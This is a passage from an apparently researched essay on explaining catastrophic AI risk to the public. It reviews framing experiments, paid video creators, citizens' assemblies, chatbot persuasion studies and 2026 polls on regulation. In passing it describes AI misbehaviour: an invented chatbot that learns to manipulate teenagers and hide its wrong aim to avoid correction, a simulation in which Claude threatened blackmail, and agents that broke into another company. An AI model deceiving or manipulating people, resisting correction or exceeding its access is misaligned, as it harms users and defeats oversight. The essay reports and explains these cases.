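| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | 0.00 |
| | 3 | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale | 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.31 on a 1–10 scale | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale | 0.00 |
| | 3 | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale | 0.22 |
| | 3 | +0.14 on a 1–10 scale | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale | 0.37 |
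| | 3 | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale | 0.67 |

Reading five headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The change was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or 6% to 7% of its range. So the theme that came last in the MaxDiff test still has an effect when people read about it on its own.

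Most of the results for immediate harms rose slightly, whereas distraction would have lowered them. The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold. This fall was probably chance, since the third experiment had more participants and didn't find it again. Still, Hoes and Gilardi are right to call their results mixed, and the table supports a less definite conclusion than the one in their article's title.

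Hoes and Gilardi describe the change as greater concern about catastrophe, but they asked what AI could do, and people can think AI is capable of something without worrying about it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They also rated the impact of both kinds of harm about the same, which is odd because an existential disaster could kill everyone. Some may have rated anything serious near the top of the scale, or not pictured what an existential disaster would involve.

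A survey respondent can rate two problems as serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't also spend it on biased hiring software. The experiments couldn't test for this kind of distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and says that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention remain open questions. The experiments also don't show what happens after months of headlines.

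An explainer who opens with everyday harms, such as lost jobs, also needs to know whether hearing about them makes people take catastrophe less seriously. Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on the effect of the extinction headlines, but one group in their study read only about immediate harms. Their data are public, so somebody could check this without running a new experiment.

### What people learn from jobs and children

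Jobs are easy to talk about because most people expect AI to cut them. Seven in ten Americans said so in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll. But when a magazine replaces Denise's nephew with an image generator, the system does what the magazine wants. It has no unintended goal, it isn't hiding anything, and the magazine could hire him back tomorrow. His story alone wouldn't help someone understand what the port's scheduling agent might do before Friday.

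The story is a better introduction to the gradual surrender of power. It contains the first two steps: AI becomes cheaper than people, and firms hand over work one task at a time because their rivals do. Denise can't learn the rest from her nephew, so the explainer has to add that people may lose the skill to check the machines, and that whoever owns the machines no longer depends on workers who could refuse an order.

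Children can lead to misalignment, if the explainer talks about how a chatbot learns as well as what happened to a child. Here is one way to do it, with an invented case:

> Suppose a company rewards a chatbot whenever teenagers keep talking to it. Lonely teenagers may talk to it more, so it could learn to keep them away from their friends, even though nobody told it to. The company's tests might miss this, because each reply looks kind. Parents can still take the phone away, but some researchers worry about a far more capable AI that has picked up a wrong aim in the same way and is running things people depend on. People would correct it if they noticed, so hiding the problem would help it keep going, perhaps until nobody could stop it. Millions could die. Other researchers think people would catch the problem in time to stop it.

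This covers all four points that earn marks on question 1 of the sample test. The sentence about the phone matters because it marks where the everyday harm ends. Without it, a listener might think a harmful chatbot is a small version of an AI takeover, even though the chatbot hasn't resisted anybody.

Listeners may remember the teenager and forget the rest. Something like this happened in the science-funding experiment in *The As-If Machine*. Of the responses grouped under the theme of failure, 13% described focusing on a personal predicament rather than on science funding as a policy. Martin might similarly conclude that children shouldn't have chatbots, which is a sensible opinion, but one he could hold without understanding anything about loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues see a political version of this problem. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing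 and independent audits, which could also reduce catastrophic risks, but they warn that it could lead only to age limits for chatbots.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that today's AI could also worsen existential risks from other sources. An explainer might say, for example, that if AI fills the internet with convincing lies, governments will find it harder to persuade people to cooperate in a pandemic. Here the everyday harm contributes to the disaster, but the listener would learn nothing about AI systems acting against their operators.

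Nobody seems to have tested whether the opening affects comprehension. A researcher could give two groups the same explanation of loss of control, opening with extinction for one group and the chatbot for the other, and then ask both groups the question about the port. She should also let people stop reading whenever they like and record where they stop, because the main purpose of an opening is to keep people reading, and a study that requires paid participants to reach the end can't measure that.

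### Choosing an opening

Extinction is a good opening for people who already know it is the subject, such as the audience at a book talk or someone who has just seen a headline about it. They want to know how it could happen, and ten minutes on layoffs would only delay the answer. Opening with extinction also makes the size of the claim clear. Rethink Priorities noted that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but could also keep people from thinking the warning is only about something like job losses.

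An everyday harm is a better opening for a listener who hasn't asked about AI risk and may walk away. The explainer should pick a harm that shares a step with the mechanism she wants to teach, even if another harm scored higher in the message test. For example, she could use the chatbot to introduce misalignment and lost jobs to introduce the surrender of power. Misuse hardly needs an everyday opening, because people can already imagine a criminal with a weapon.

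She should also say early on where the conversation is going. "I'll start with chatbots, but what worries some researchers is much bigger" is enough. If Denise thinks they are talking about her nephew and learns fifteen minutes later that the subject was human extinction, she may well feel tricked, and she'll be less inclined to listen to the next person who brings it up.

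## Choosing the speaker and the medium

Denise is unlikely to read a book about AI or attend a talk at Harvard, but she watches videos while a customer's hair colour develops, and she has started asking a chatbot about her accounts. An explainer who wants to reach her has to use the media she already uses. The media with the largest audiences mostly give people a few minutes of explanation and no chance to ask questions.

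| Medium | Audience | Time each person spends | Can they ask questions? | Evidence of learning about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online video | Up to millions | Minutes | Only in the comments | Viewing figures only |
| Book or documentary | Thousands to millions | Hours | No | Reviews and sales only |
| News report | Up to millions | A minute or two | No | Readers remember facts straight afterwards |
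| Public talk | Usually hundreds | About an hour | A few of them can | Opinions changed at Harvard, but nobody tested comprehension |
| Citizens' assembly | Dozens to hundreds | A weekend or more | Yes, of experts | Opinion surveys, on other questions about AI |
| Chatbot | Potentially hundreds of millions | As long as they like | Yes, any number | People feel they have learned, on other subjects |

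Nobody seems to have published a test of what people understood about AI risk after watching a video or film, reading a book or talking to a chatbot. A book has room for every step of the argument and the main objections, although readers can still miss some of them. News reports usually cover recent events better than they explain why those events might matter, so they work best for people who already know the argument.

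### Paid video creators

For about a decade, groups that worry about extinction from AI mostly tried to convince elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that by April 2026 some of them had begun paying people with large online audiences. All the videos on the British non-profit ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One video it paid for elsewhere got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since the previous year. In Berkeley, about a dozen creators had just finished an eight-week fellowship on covering AI.

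The creators also reach different people. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, talks about AI mainly in terms of work, and about 70% of her audience are women, many of them from the African diaspora. Most of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, which may help them avoid jargon such as "mesa-optimizer". The risk is that they will give a large audience explanations they only half understand themselves.

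A large audience doesn't show that anyone understood. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows that his video on the Anthropic simulation in which Claude threatened blackmail had flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. The new title attracted far more viewers but didn't explain the risk any better, and it probably appeals to Martin because he already believes that machines hate people.

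Minutes watched, like views, are a poor starting point for measuring comprehension. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* estimates that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing, which could be one person watching for two hours or 120 people leaving after a minute. A more careful method multiplies viewing time by scores for the audience, the accuracy of the message and how well it fits the funder's aims. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* endorses those three scores but argues that minutes are the wrong starting point if the aim is to get people to act.

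Suppose a video lasts ten minutes, so that a dollar buys 12 complete viewings. In a randomised trial, 40% of the people who watch it meet the standard for comprehension, compared with 30% of those who watch something about telephones. Each viewing then produces an average of 0.1 extra people who understand, at a cost of about 83 cents each (1 ÷ (12 × 0.1)). If the video raises the share only from 30% to 31%, the cost is $8.33 each, even though the viewing figures are the same.

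A trial overstates how well a video works, because participants are paid to watch to the end. YouTube shows creators when viewers leave, so a creator can at least check how many were still watching when the video explained why an AI system might hide a problem.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose a few dozen or a few hundred people at random, give them balanced reading and let them question experts before they make recommendations. In a report carried in the Living Library's *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, the organisation DemNext says that more than 1,000 such processes have taken place worldwide, but that they are expensive, slow and hard to scale.

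A deliberative poll also surveys the participants before and after. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one in which small groups discussed proposals about AI and then put their questions to experts in larger sessions. About 1,000 other people answered both surveys without taking part in the discussions, and they served as the control group that the Harvard event lacked. A deliberative poll would be a very good setting for learning a difficult argument, because people who get stuck can ask questions.

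So far, the forums on AI have mostly discussed other things:

- In October 2025, 202 Americans and a further 52 people from Colorado considered a Colorado law on AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and housing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.
- Another Stanford forum dealt with AI agents. *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026) puts the number of participants, from the United States and India, at 503. They were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters but became more open to it if an agent had to get approval before finalising an action, as Stanford CDDRL reports.
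- In November 2025, 40 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on responsible AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. Their joint message was that AI may be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

The second group came closest to the subject, because requiring approval is one of the precautions that could earn a mark in the question about the port. But participants might want approval simply because they don't trust an agent with their money.

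These forums report what people favoured, but not whether they could explain anything. Deliberative polls on other subjects have done both. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell's study of a British poll on crime, published in 2002, included factual questions and found that participants knew more at the end. Organisers of a forum on advanced AI could add the sample test at little expense. With groups the size of those in the national Colorado exercise (202 participants and 273 controls), they could expect to detect a rise in comprehension from 30% to about 43%. An assembly of 40 is far too small to detect such a rise, but its members could write out the argument in their own words, and the organisers could publish what they wrote.

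Hardly anyone will ever sit on an assembly. The questions asked at one would be useful to Denise because they came from people like her, but she could watch them only if the organisers had filmed them.

### Chatbots as explainers

A chatbot seems able to reach as many people as a video and also take questions, as a speaker at an assembly can. It can explain the same step repeatedly, and Denise can ask it things she would be embarrassed to ask a person. But the best recent evidence on conversations with chatbots is about persuasion.

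*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, some of them world champions. In a separate experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm.

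The AI systems won largely because they wrote so much. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims also changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. The experiment didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so it may not be the whole explanation.

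People couldn't tell when their partner was wrong, which is worrying for an honest explainer. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that one had learned a lot. So if Denise says that a chatbot taught her a great deal about AI risk, that is very little evidence that its claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test comprehension, and none of the policies they used was about catastrophic AI risk.

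The most persuasive method, making many claims quickly, is close to the opposite of good teaching. A listener who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes can't examine many of them, and an explanation of loss of control needs only about four. Someone setting up a chatbot to explain AI risk could instead tell it to give one step at a time in about 50 words, ask the listener to restate each step in their own words, say which steps are disputed, and give the best objection before the listener asks. This would probably change fewer minds, but that is a reasonable trade-off for letting listeners examine the argument.

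To check whether such a chatbot teaches or merely persuades, a researcher can randomly assign people to a version that argues that loss of control is likely or one that argues that it is unlikely, then give both groups the comprehension test. If the groups end up with opposite opinions and neither can explain the argument, the chatbot has only persuaded them. If both can explain it and name an objection, the chatbot has taught them something, whatever they now believe. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes a different standard, that a chatbot should change people's views in the way a deliberative poll on the same topic would. This standard is useful for spotting a biased system, but a chatbot could produce the same average opinion as the poll by telling people things that aren't true.

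The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Campaigners probably can't rely on one conversation to settle someone's view of AI risk.

Chatbots have two further drawbacks. First, some people won't use them to learn about AI risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 people, reports an "AI penalty" when a machine rather than a person runs a public discussion. Second, the companies that make the main chatbots have an interest in what the public thinks of AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. A listener should therefore put the same question to chatbots from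 two competing companies and check anything important elsewhere.

### Whom people believe

Leaders of AI companies start at a disadvantage. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. This is consistent with Engagious' focus groups, where three executives' warnings didn't convince the conservatives. But the poll asked about the leaders in general, and people who distrust them may still believe them when they say their own products are dangerous.

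*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to deal with safeguards for AI. The question was about who should handle the problem, which isn't quite the same as whose account of it people believe. A scientist who explains catastrophic risk should still say which of her claims most colleagues would accept.

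Former employees know a company from the inside and no longer depend on it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to a CNN interview reposted in *How could AI produce catastrophe, and what can prevent that?* (Zuesse, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo gave up $2 million when he left OpenAI, according to the interview summary in *He Risked Everything To Warn You* (seemorerocks). A sacrifice like that is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Listeners should separate what former employees saw, such as a test the company skipped, from what they predict, because their old jobs gave them much less special knowledge of the future.

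Politicians can reach people who would never look for the subject. Bernie Sanders appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a campaigner who was delighted to have Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the same side as Sanders. Each of them will also put some people off. An explainer who uses politicians should probably use two from opposing parties, or listeners may see worry about AI as one party's position.

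Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives people the same explanation of AI risk from different speakers and then tests them. Without that evidence, a speaker the listener already knows may be the best choice. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to persuaders whom people know and trust, because the persuaders in their experiments were all strangers. The customer who told Denise about rivalry between AI companies had no credentials, but Denise had been cutting her hair for years and could interrupt her.

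### Whether company warnings are marketing

People who call the warnings marketing argue that saying a product might overpower humanity implies that it is extremely powerful, which could help a company sell shares. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says that companies use fear of rogue machines to escape responsibility, according to the debate summary in seemorerocks's *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*. One of the reporters in Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered* thinks that some of the industry's warnings rest on a few incidents with cherry-picked details, and that talk of AI with intentions helps companies push for regulation that suits them. She points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were following instructions to pass a test. That is a fair correction to the science-fiction version, but nobody told the agents to break into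 another company.

Coxon insists "This is not a marketing stunt". He says that many executives and senior researchers express the same fears in private but tone down their language in public. Much of the industry's money also supports the opposite message. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others call people who warn about catastrophe "doomers", which would be odd if the whole industry wanted the public to be afraid. These groups complain that the warnings lead to rules that would favour Anthropic. This charge of self-interest is more plausible, because one company can gain from a rule that hurts its rivals.

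Some people in the industry probably have both motives. Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, but he thinks many advocates are too cosy with them. Motive matters a lot when a company reports something that outsiders can't check, such as an internal test. It matters much less for the argument about loss of control, because Denise can examine each step herself, and people who own no AI shares also make it.

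### Saying who paid

Critics similarly charge that funded creators are campaigners whom viewers mistake for independent voices. The charge has some basis, since the Berkeley fellowship required 60% of a creator's output during its eight weeks to be about AI's effects on society. A regular viewer might assume the creator had simply taken an interest in the subject, and would want to know that a fellowship had supported the work.

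The defence is that funding a subject doesn't mean dictating a conclusion. The fellowship's rule covered topics such as automation at work as well as catastrophe, and not every video backed by these groups makes the most extreme claims. Hank Green, who did the paid post for *SciShow*, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", and he has interviewed people on several sides without sponsorship. Still, funders choose whom to pay, so the selection of creators can be one-sided even if each creator is honest. The newspaper doesn't report how the sponsored videos were labelled, so the charge of concealment is unproven for those videos.

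The evidence of concealment is stronger for some campaigns that favour the industry. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 people on X had "likely" been paid to promote articles that included defences of chip sales and attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention sponsorship, but one did and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, which campaigns against the AI industry's conduct. In *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, Radauskas (2026) treats the payments as alleged. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* repeats *WIRED*'s report that Build American AI paid for posts about family life and American AI. Some of these posts carried an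 advertising label that didn't make the funder clear.

A disclosure label can also be too well hidden to be useful. In a California election campaign, one influencer put the disclosure at the bottom of a caption, where people saw it only if they clicked "see more", according to User Mag's *No, Creators Don't Deserve to Be Paid for This*. The law professor Larry Lessig told the newsletter that paid posts of this kind make it harder for unpaid people to be believed. That would hurt honest explainers of AI risk, whichever side paid for the posts.

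Woodhouse does better in *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, where he tells readers in the first two sentences that he works for The Midas Project and that his job is to make YouTube videos. A sponsored creator could make a similar disclosure at the start of a video: "A group that campaigns about AI risk paid me to make this, and it read the script before I filmed it." Denise would probably keep watching, since she is used to less candid sales pitches from shampoo reps.

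## Whether understanding leads to support for regulation

Groups that pay for videos about AI risk usually hope that viewers who understand the danger will support laws to reduce it. But most Americans already support such laws, and probably few of them could explain how AI might cause a catastrophe.

### What Americans said in September 2026

Five national polls asked about AI in September 2026. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, so AI was in the news more than usual. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers Public First's poll for Politico, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The other three are from CBS News, Quinnipiac University Poll and AP-NORC (*Most adults think AI is developing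 too fast*, 2026). The table shortens the questions.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| | | Should developers pause, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should happen to the pace of development? | Most want to slow it, not stop it |
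| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| | | Which matters more, developing AI safely or staying ahead of other countries? | 73% safely, 23% staying ahead |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, adults | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

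Sixty-three percent of respondents chose one of Politico's three answers about risk. About two-fifths of them chose "moderate", which could mean one chance in three to one person and one in a hundred to another. The question also set no deadline, so someone who expects trouble in 2500 could give the same answer as Coxon.

The question about a pause attached a reason to each option. People could say that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Anyone who wanted a pause but finds today's AI useless had to call it good enough to choose the first option. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22% of respondents answered "don't know", compared with 16% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 13% of Kamala Harris's. People who voted for neither must therefore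 have been unsure much more often, and many of them presumably don't vote at all.

Democrats and Republicans differ less than one might expect. In Politico's poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. AP-NORC found a wider gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI is developing too fast. Among the online polls, AP-NORC had the most reliable sample because its researchers recruit panelists at random, while most online panels consist of volunteers.

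### Earlier polls, later polls and other countries

The news in September can't have created this support, because most of it was there a year earlier. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll for the American campaign group Demand Progress, found in October 2025 that 76% of adults thought AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,330 citizens in February and March, and 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked almost the same question twice, and the share who said that the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

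The latest figures are similar. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Support for regulation therefore rose only slightly during a year in which AI agents broke into a company and several insiders warned of extinction.

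Later polls have asked about more ambitious measures. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of October that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Hart Research questioned 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states between 26 October and 3 November. It found that 88% wanted the party's next presidential candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year in office, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*. A group that campaigns for regulation shared the result at a meeting it hosted for Democratic strategists. Primary voters also care more about politics than most people do.

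There is less evidence from outside the United States. Pollsters asked 1,800 Russians online on 3–6 November whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that over 60% called them justified, but its figures of 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather" add up to 59%. Another 31% called the fears exaggerated. Among those over 60, 68% called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. The question was about loss of control, not regulation. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of European countries in which men were more positive about AI than women in every country. Navigator Research found a similar gap in America, where 45% of women and 34% of men felt more anxious than hopeful.

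People can want AI regulated without rejecting it. For example, someone can look forward to new medicines from AI and still want an inspector to check the company that makes the AI. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which most participants held optimistic views about AI and disagreed with extremely negative ones. A July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

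### Whether people who know more want more regulation

The simplest evidence comes from surveys that measure both knowledge and policy views. The best example is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, the poll of 2,000 Americans conducted for the Future of Life Institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette asked people to rate their own knowledge and to say which of 16 things AI could already do. These included translating correctly, which AI can do, and feeling genuine emotions, which counted as something it can't do. Twelve or more correct answers counted as a high score, and seven or fewer as a low one.

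| Opinion | High score (24% of people) | Moderate score (61%) | Low score (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build superhuman AI, or should wait until they have confirmed that it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to build AI as capable as human experts | 91% | 83% | 68% |

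The 23-point gap in the first row is far too large to be chance, with roughly 480 people in the high group and 300 in the low one. (Bryson Gillette also published figures on the same question about expert-level AI, but those for high scorers add up to 109%, so at least one must be wrong.)

Knowledge may not have made people more cautious, because the score partly measures whether they have heard warnings about AI. Fewer than half of respondents knew that AI can already deceive humans, and even fewer knew that it can take steps to avoid being shut down. Both items were on the list, and someone who had read a lot of warnings about AI would get both right.

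High scorers were more impressed by the risks, but they were also more impressed by the prospect of cures (third row of the table). This may simply be because people who have thought about AI are more willing to call any reason a good one, while those who haven't choose "not sure". High scorers were also older and better educated. Nearly half were 55 or over, and older people in the survey tended to be more cautious about AI. Bryson Gillette doesn't adjust for these differences.

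People who *said* they knew a lot had quite different opinions. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who said they worked in AI, compared with 39% of low scorers. Some of the self-described experts may have overrated themselves, as Verí's results would suggest, and people who work in AI also have a financial interest in it. In the study Hedrih describes, people more familiar with technology also viewed AI's large-scale effects more favourably. Whether knowledge appears to go with caution or enthusiasm therefore depends on whether researchers test it or rely on self-reports.

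Knowledge may be more closely related to which rules people prefer than to whether they want any. High scorers' first choice was to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals, and their second was slow, heavily regulated development. Low scorers put heavy regulation first and an immediate pause second. A pause is the easiest measure to understand because it doesn't require people to imagine how an inspector would test an AI system.

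As with the literacy tests, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a person understands a mechanism.

### The experiment on fear and hope

An experiment is better evidence than a survey because it randomly assigns what people read. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Roniger ran for a master's degree at Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read an article about catastrophic risk, and the fourth was the control.

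All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might lead to catastrophe, because bad actors used them or because they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Afterwards, people reported how they had felt while reading and answered questions about risk and policy, several of which Roniger took from Rethink Priorities' 2023 polls.

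The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to rate existential risk "extremely low" on a scale from 1 to 7, and 9% of them rated it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, and it would probably have had a larger effect if they had believed it more.

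For policy, the results depended on the measure:

- **A federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.** All three articles raised support above the level in the control group. Support was highest among those who read the hopeful one, but the differences between the three articles weren't statistically significant.
- **A six-month pause on some AI development.** The fearful article did best. People who felt more fear were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hope were less likely to. Women and older people also supported it more.

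The hopeful article did best in this sample, but a repeat of the experiment could easily produce a different order, so the result doesn't establish that hope is better than fear at winning support for regulation. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people. On a yes-or-no question, a comparison between groups of that size can reliably detect a difference between 60% and 71%, but not one between 60% and 65%.

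Roniger also used mediation analysis to try to find out why the articles worked. This method checks whether an article changes something such as readers' fear, and whether readers with more of it support the policy more. The hopeful article seemed to increase support for the agency partly because readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. Fear was also associated with more support for the agency, so the hopeful article didn't work simply by making people feel hopeful.

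This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest. Roniger randomly assigned people to articles, but she couldn't randomly assign fear or the belief that regulation works. People who already liked regulation might say it works for that reason. As a reader pointed out, there was only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the writing could also explain the differences. Roniger advises caution in interpreting the results because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had only a summer for the work.

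Her idea about effectiveness is still plausible on other grounds, since someone who learns that AI could kill everyone but hears of nothing that would help has little reason to write to a politician. In a reply to comments, Roniger also noted that Republicans in her study saw more risk from AI but supported regulation less. A lack of information about the danger might not explain their lower support.

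Roniger's experiment doesn't show whether the people who supported an agency had understood the articles. All three articles mentioned the same two dangers, which may be why all three raised support. But participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, as may have happened in Wilson's pilot.

### A test of whether comprehension matters

No published study seems to have explained to people a way AI could cause a catastrophe, tested whether they understood it, and then checked whether those who understood were the ones who changed their minds about policy.

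Suppose a researcher gives half her participants the 200-word explanation of loss of control and the other half an equally long text about telephones. Comprehension is 40% in the group that read the explanation and 30% in the telephone group, and support for compulsory safety tests is 80% and 60%. The explanation made only ten more people in every hundred understand. Even if all ten switched from opposing the tests to supporting them because of what they had learned, she could attribute only half of the 20-point rise in support to understanding. The other half must have come from something else, such as alarm, trust in the writer or a demand effect.

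A realistic effect would be much smaller. If understanding the argument made a person 20 percentage points more likely to support the tests, those extra ten people would raise support by two points (10 × 0.2). Detecting a rise from 60% to 62% would take more than 9,300 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for comprehension. Teaching fewer people more thoroughly would be more practical. On the same assumption, an hour's lesson that raised comprehension from 30% to 80% would raise support by ten points, and 356 people per group would be enough to detect that.

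The researcher would still have to rule out alarm as the cause of any rise in support for regulation. She could give the comparison group a text that is just as frightening but explains nothing, perhaps a list of warnings from eminent people. If support rises equally in both groups, understanding probably has little effect.

She should also ask about several measures, including some that wouldn't help. Age limits for chatbots wouldn't do much to prevent loss of control, whereas compulsory incident reporting might. A person who understands the argument ought to support the useful measures more than the useless ones, so she should look for a wider gap between the two, which could appear even if total support falls. Martin supports everything on the list, so his answers show no gap. Denise opposes a pause because she thinks people would notice a misbehaving system in time, but that belief gives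 her a good reason to want incident reports, since people can't notice what a company keeps quiet about.

### Support that doesn't depend on understanding

Polls suggest that many people support regulation without understanding the risk. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans want independent safety standards, while Searchlight had found a year earlier that only 28% knew how a chatbot produces an answer. If both figures still hold, at least 58% of Americans want the standards without knowing how a chatbot produces an answer. This is only indirect evidence, because someone could follow the argument about misuse without that knowledge.

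People can support regulation without worrying about catastrophe. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported the standards, so at least 13% supported the standards without saying they were concerned. That is nearly half of the 27% who weren't concerned or gave no answer. Engagious likewise found that people in its focus groups supported specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

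Navigator Research found a similar pattern. People who rarely or never use AI were far more anxious than hopeful about it (58% to 11%), while frequent users were more hopeful than anxious (40% to 26%). Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, only slightly below the 66% of all adults who did. Even among people who said they love the technology, 57% wanted more regulation.

Other concerns can also motivate people, as the votes on data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI systems run on, show. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and opponents of building them won 40, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Researchers writing in Talking Points Memo (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026) had surveyed 1,000 adults that August and asked them to explain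 their views in their own words. Of those surveyed, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Another 13% expressed general distrust of AI and the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before any massive deployment.

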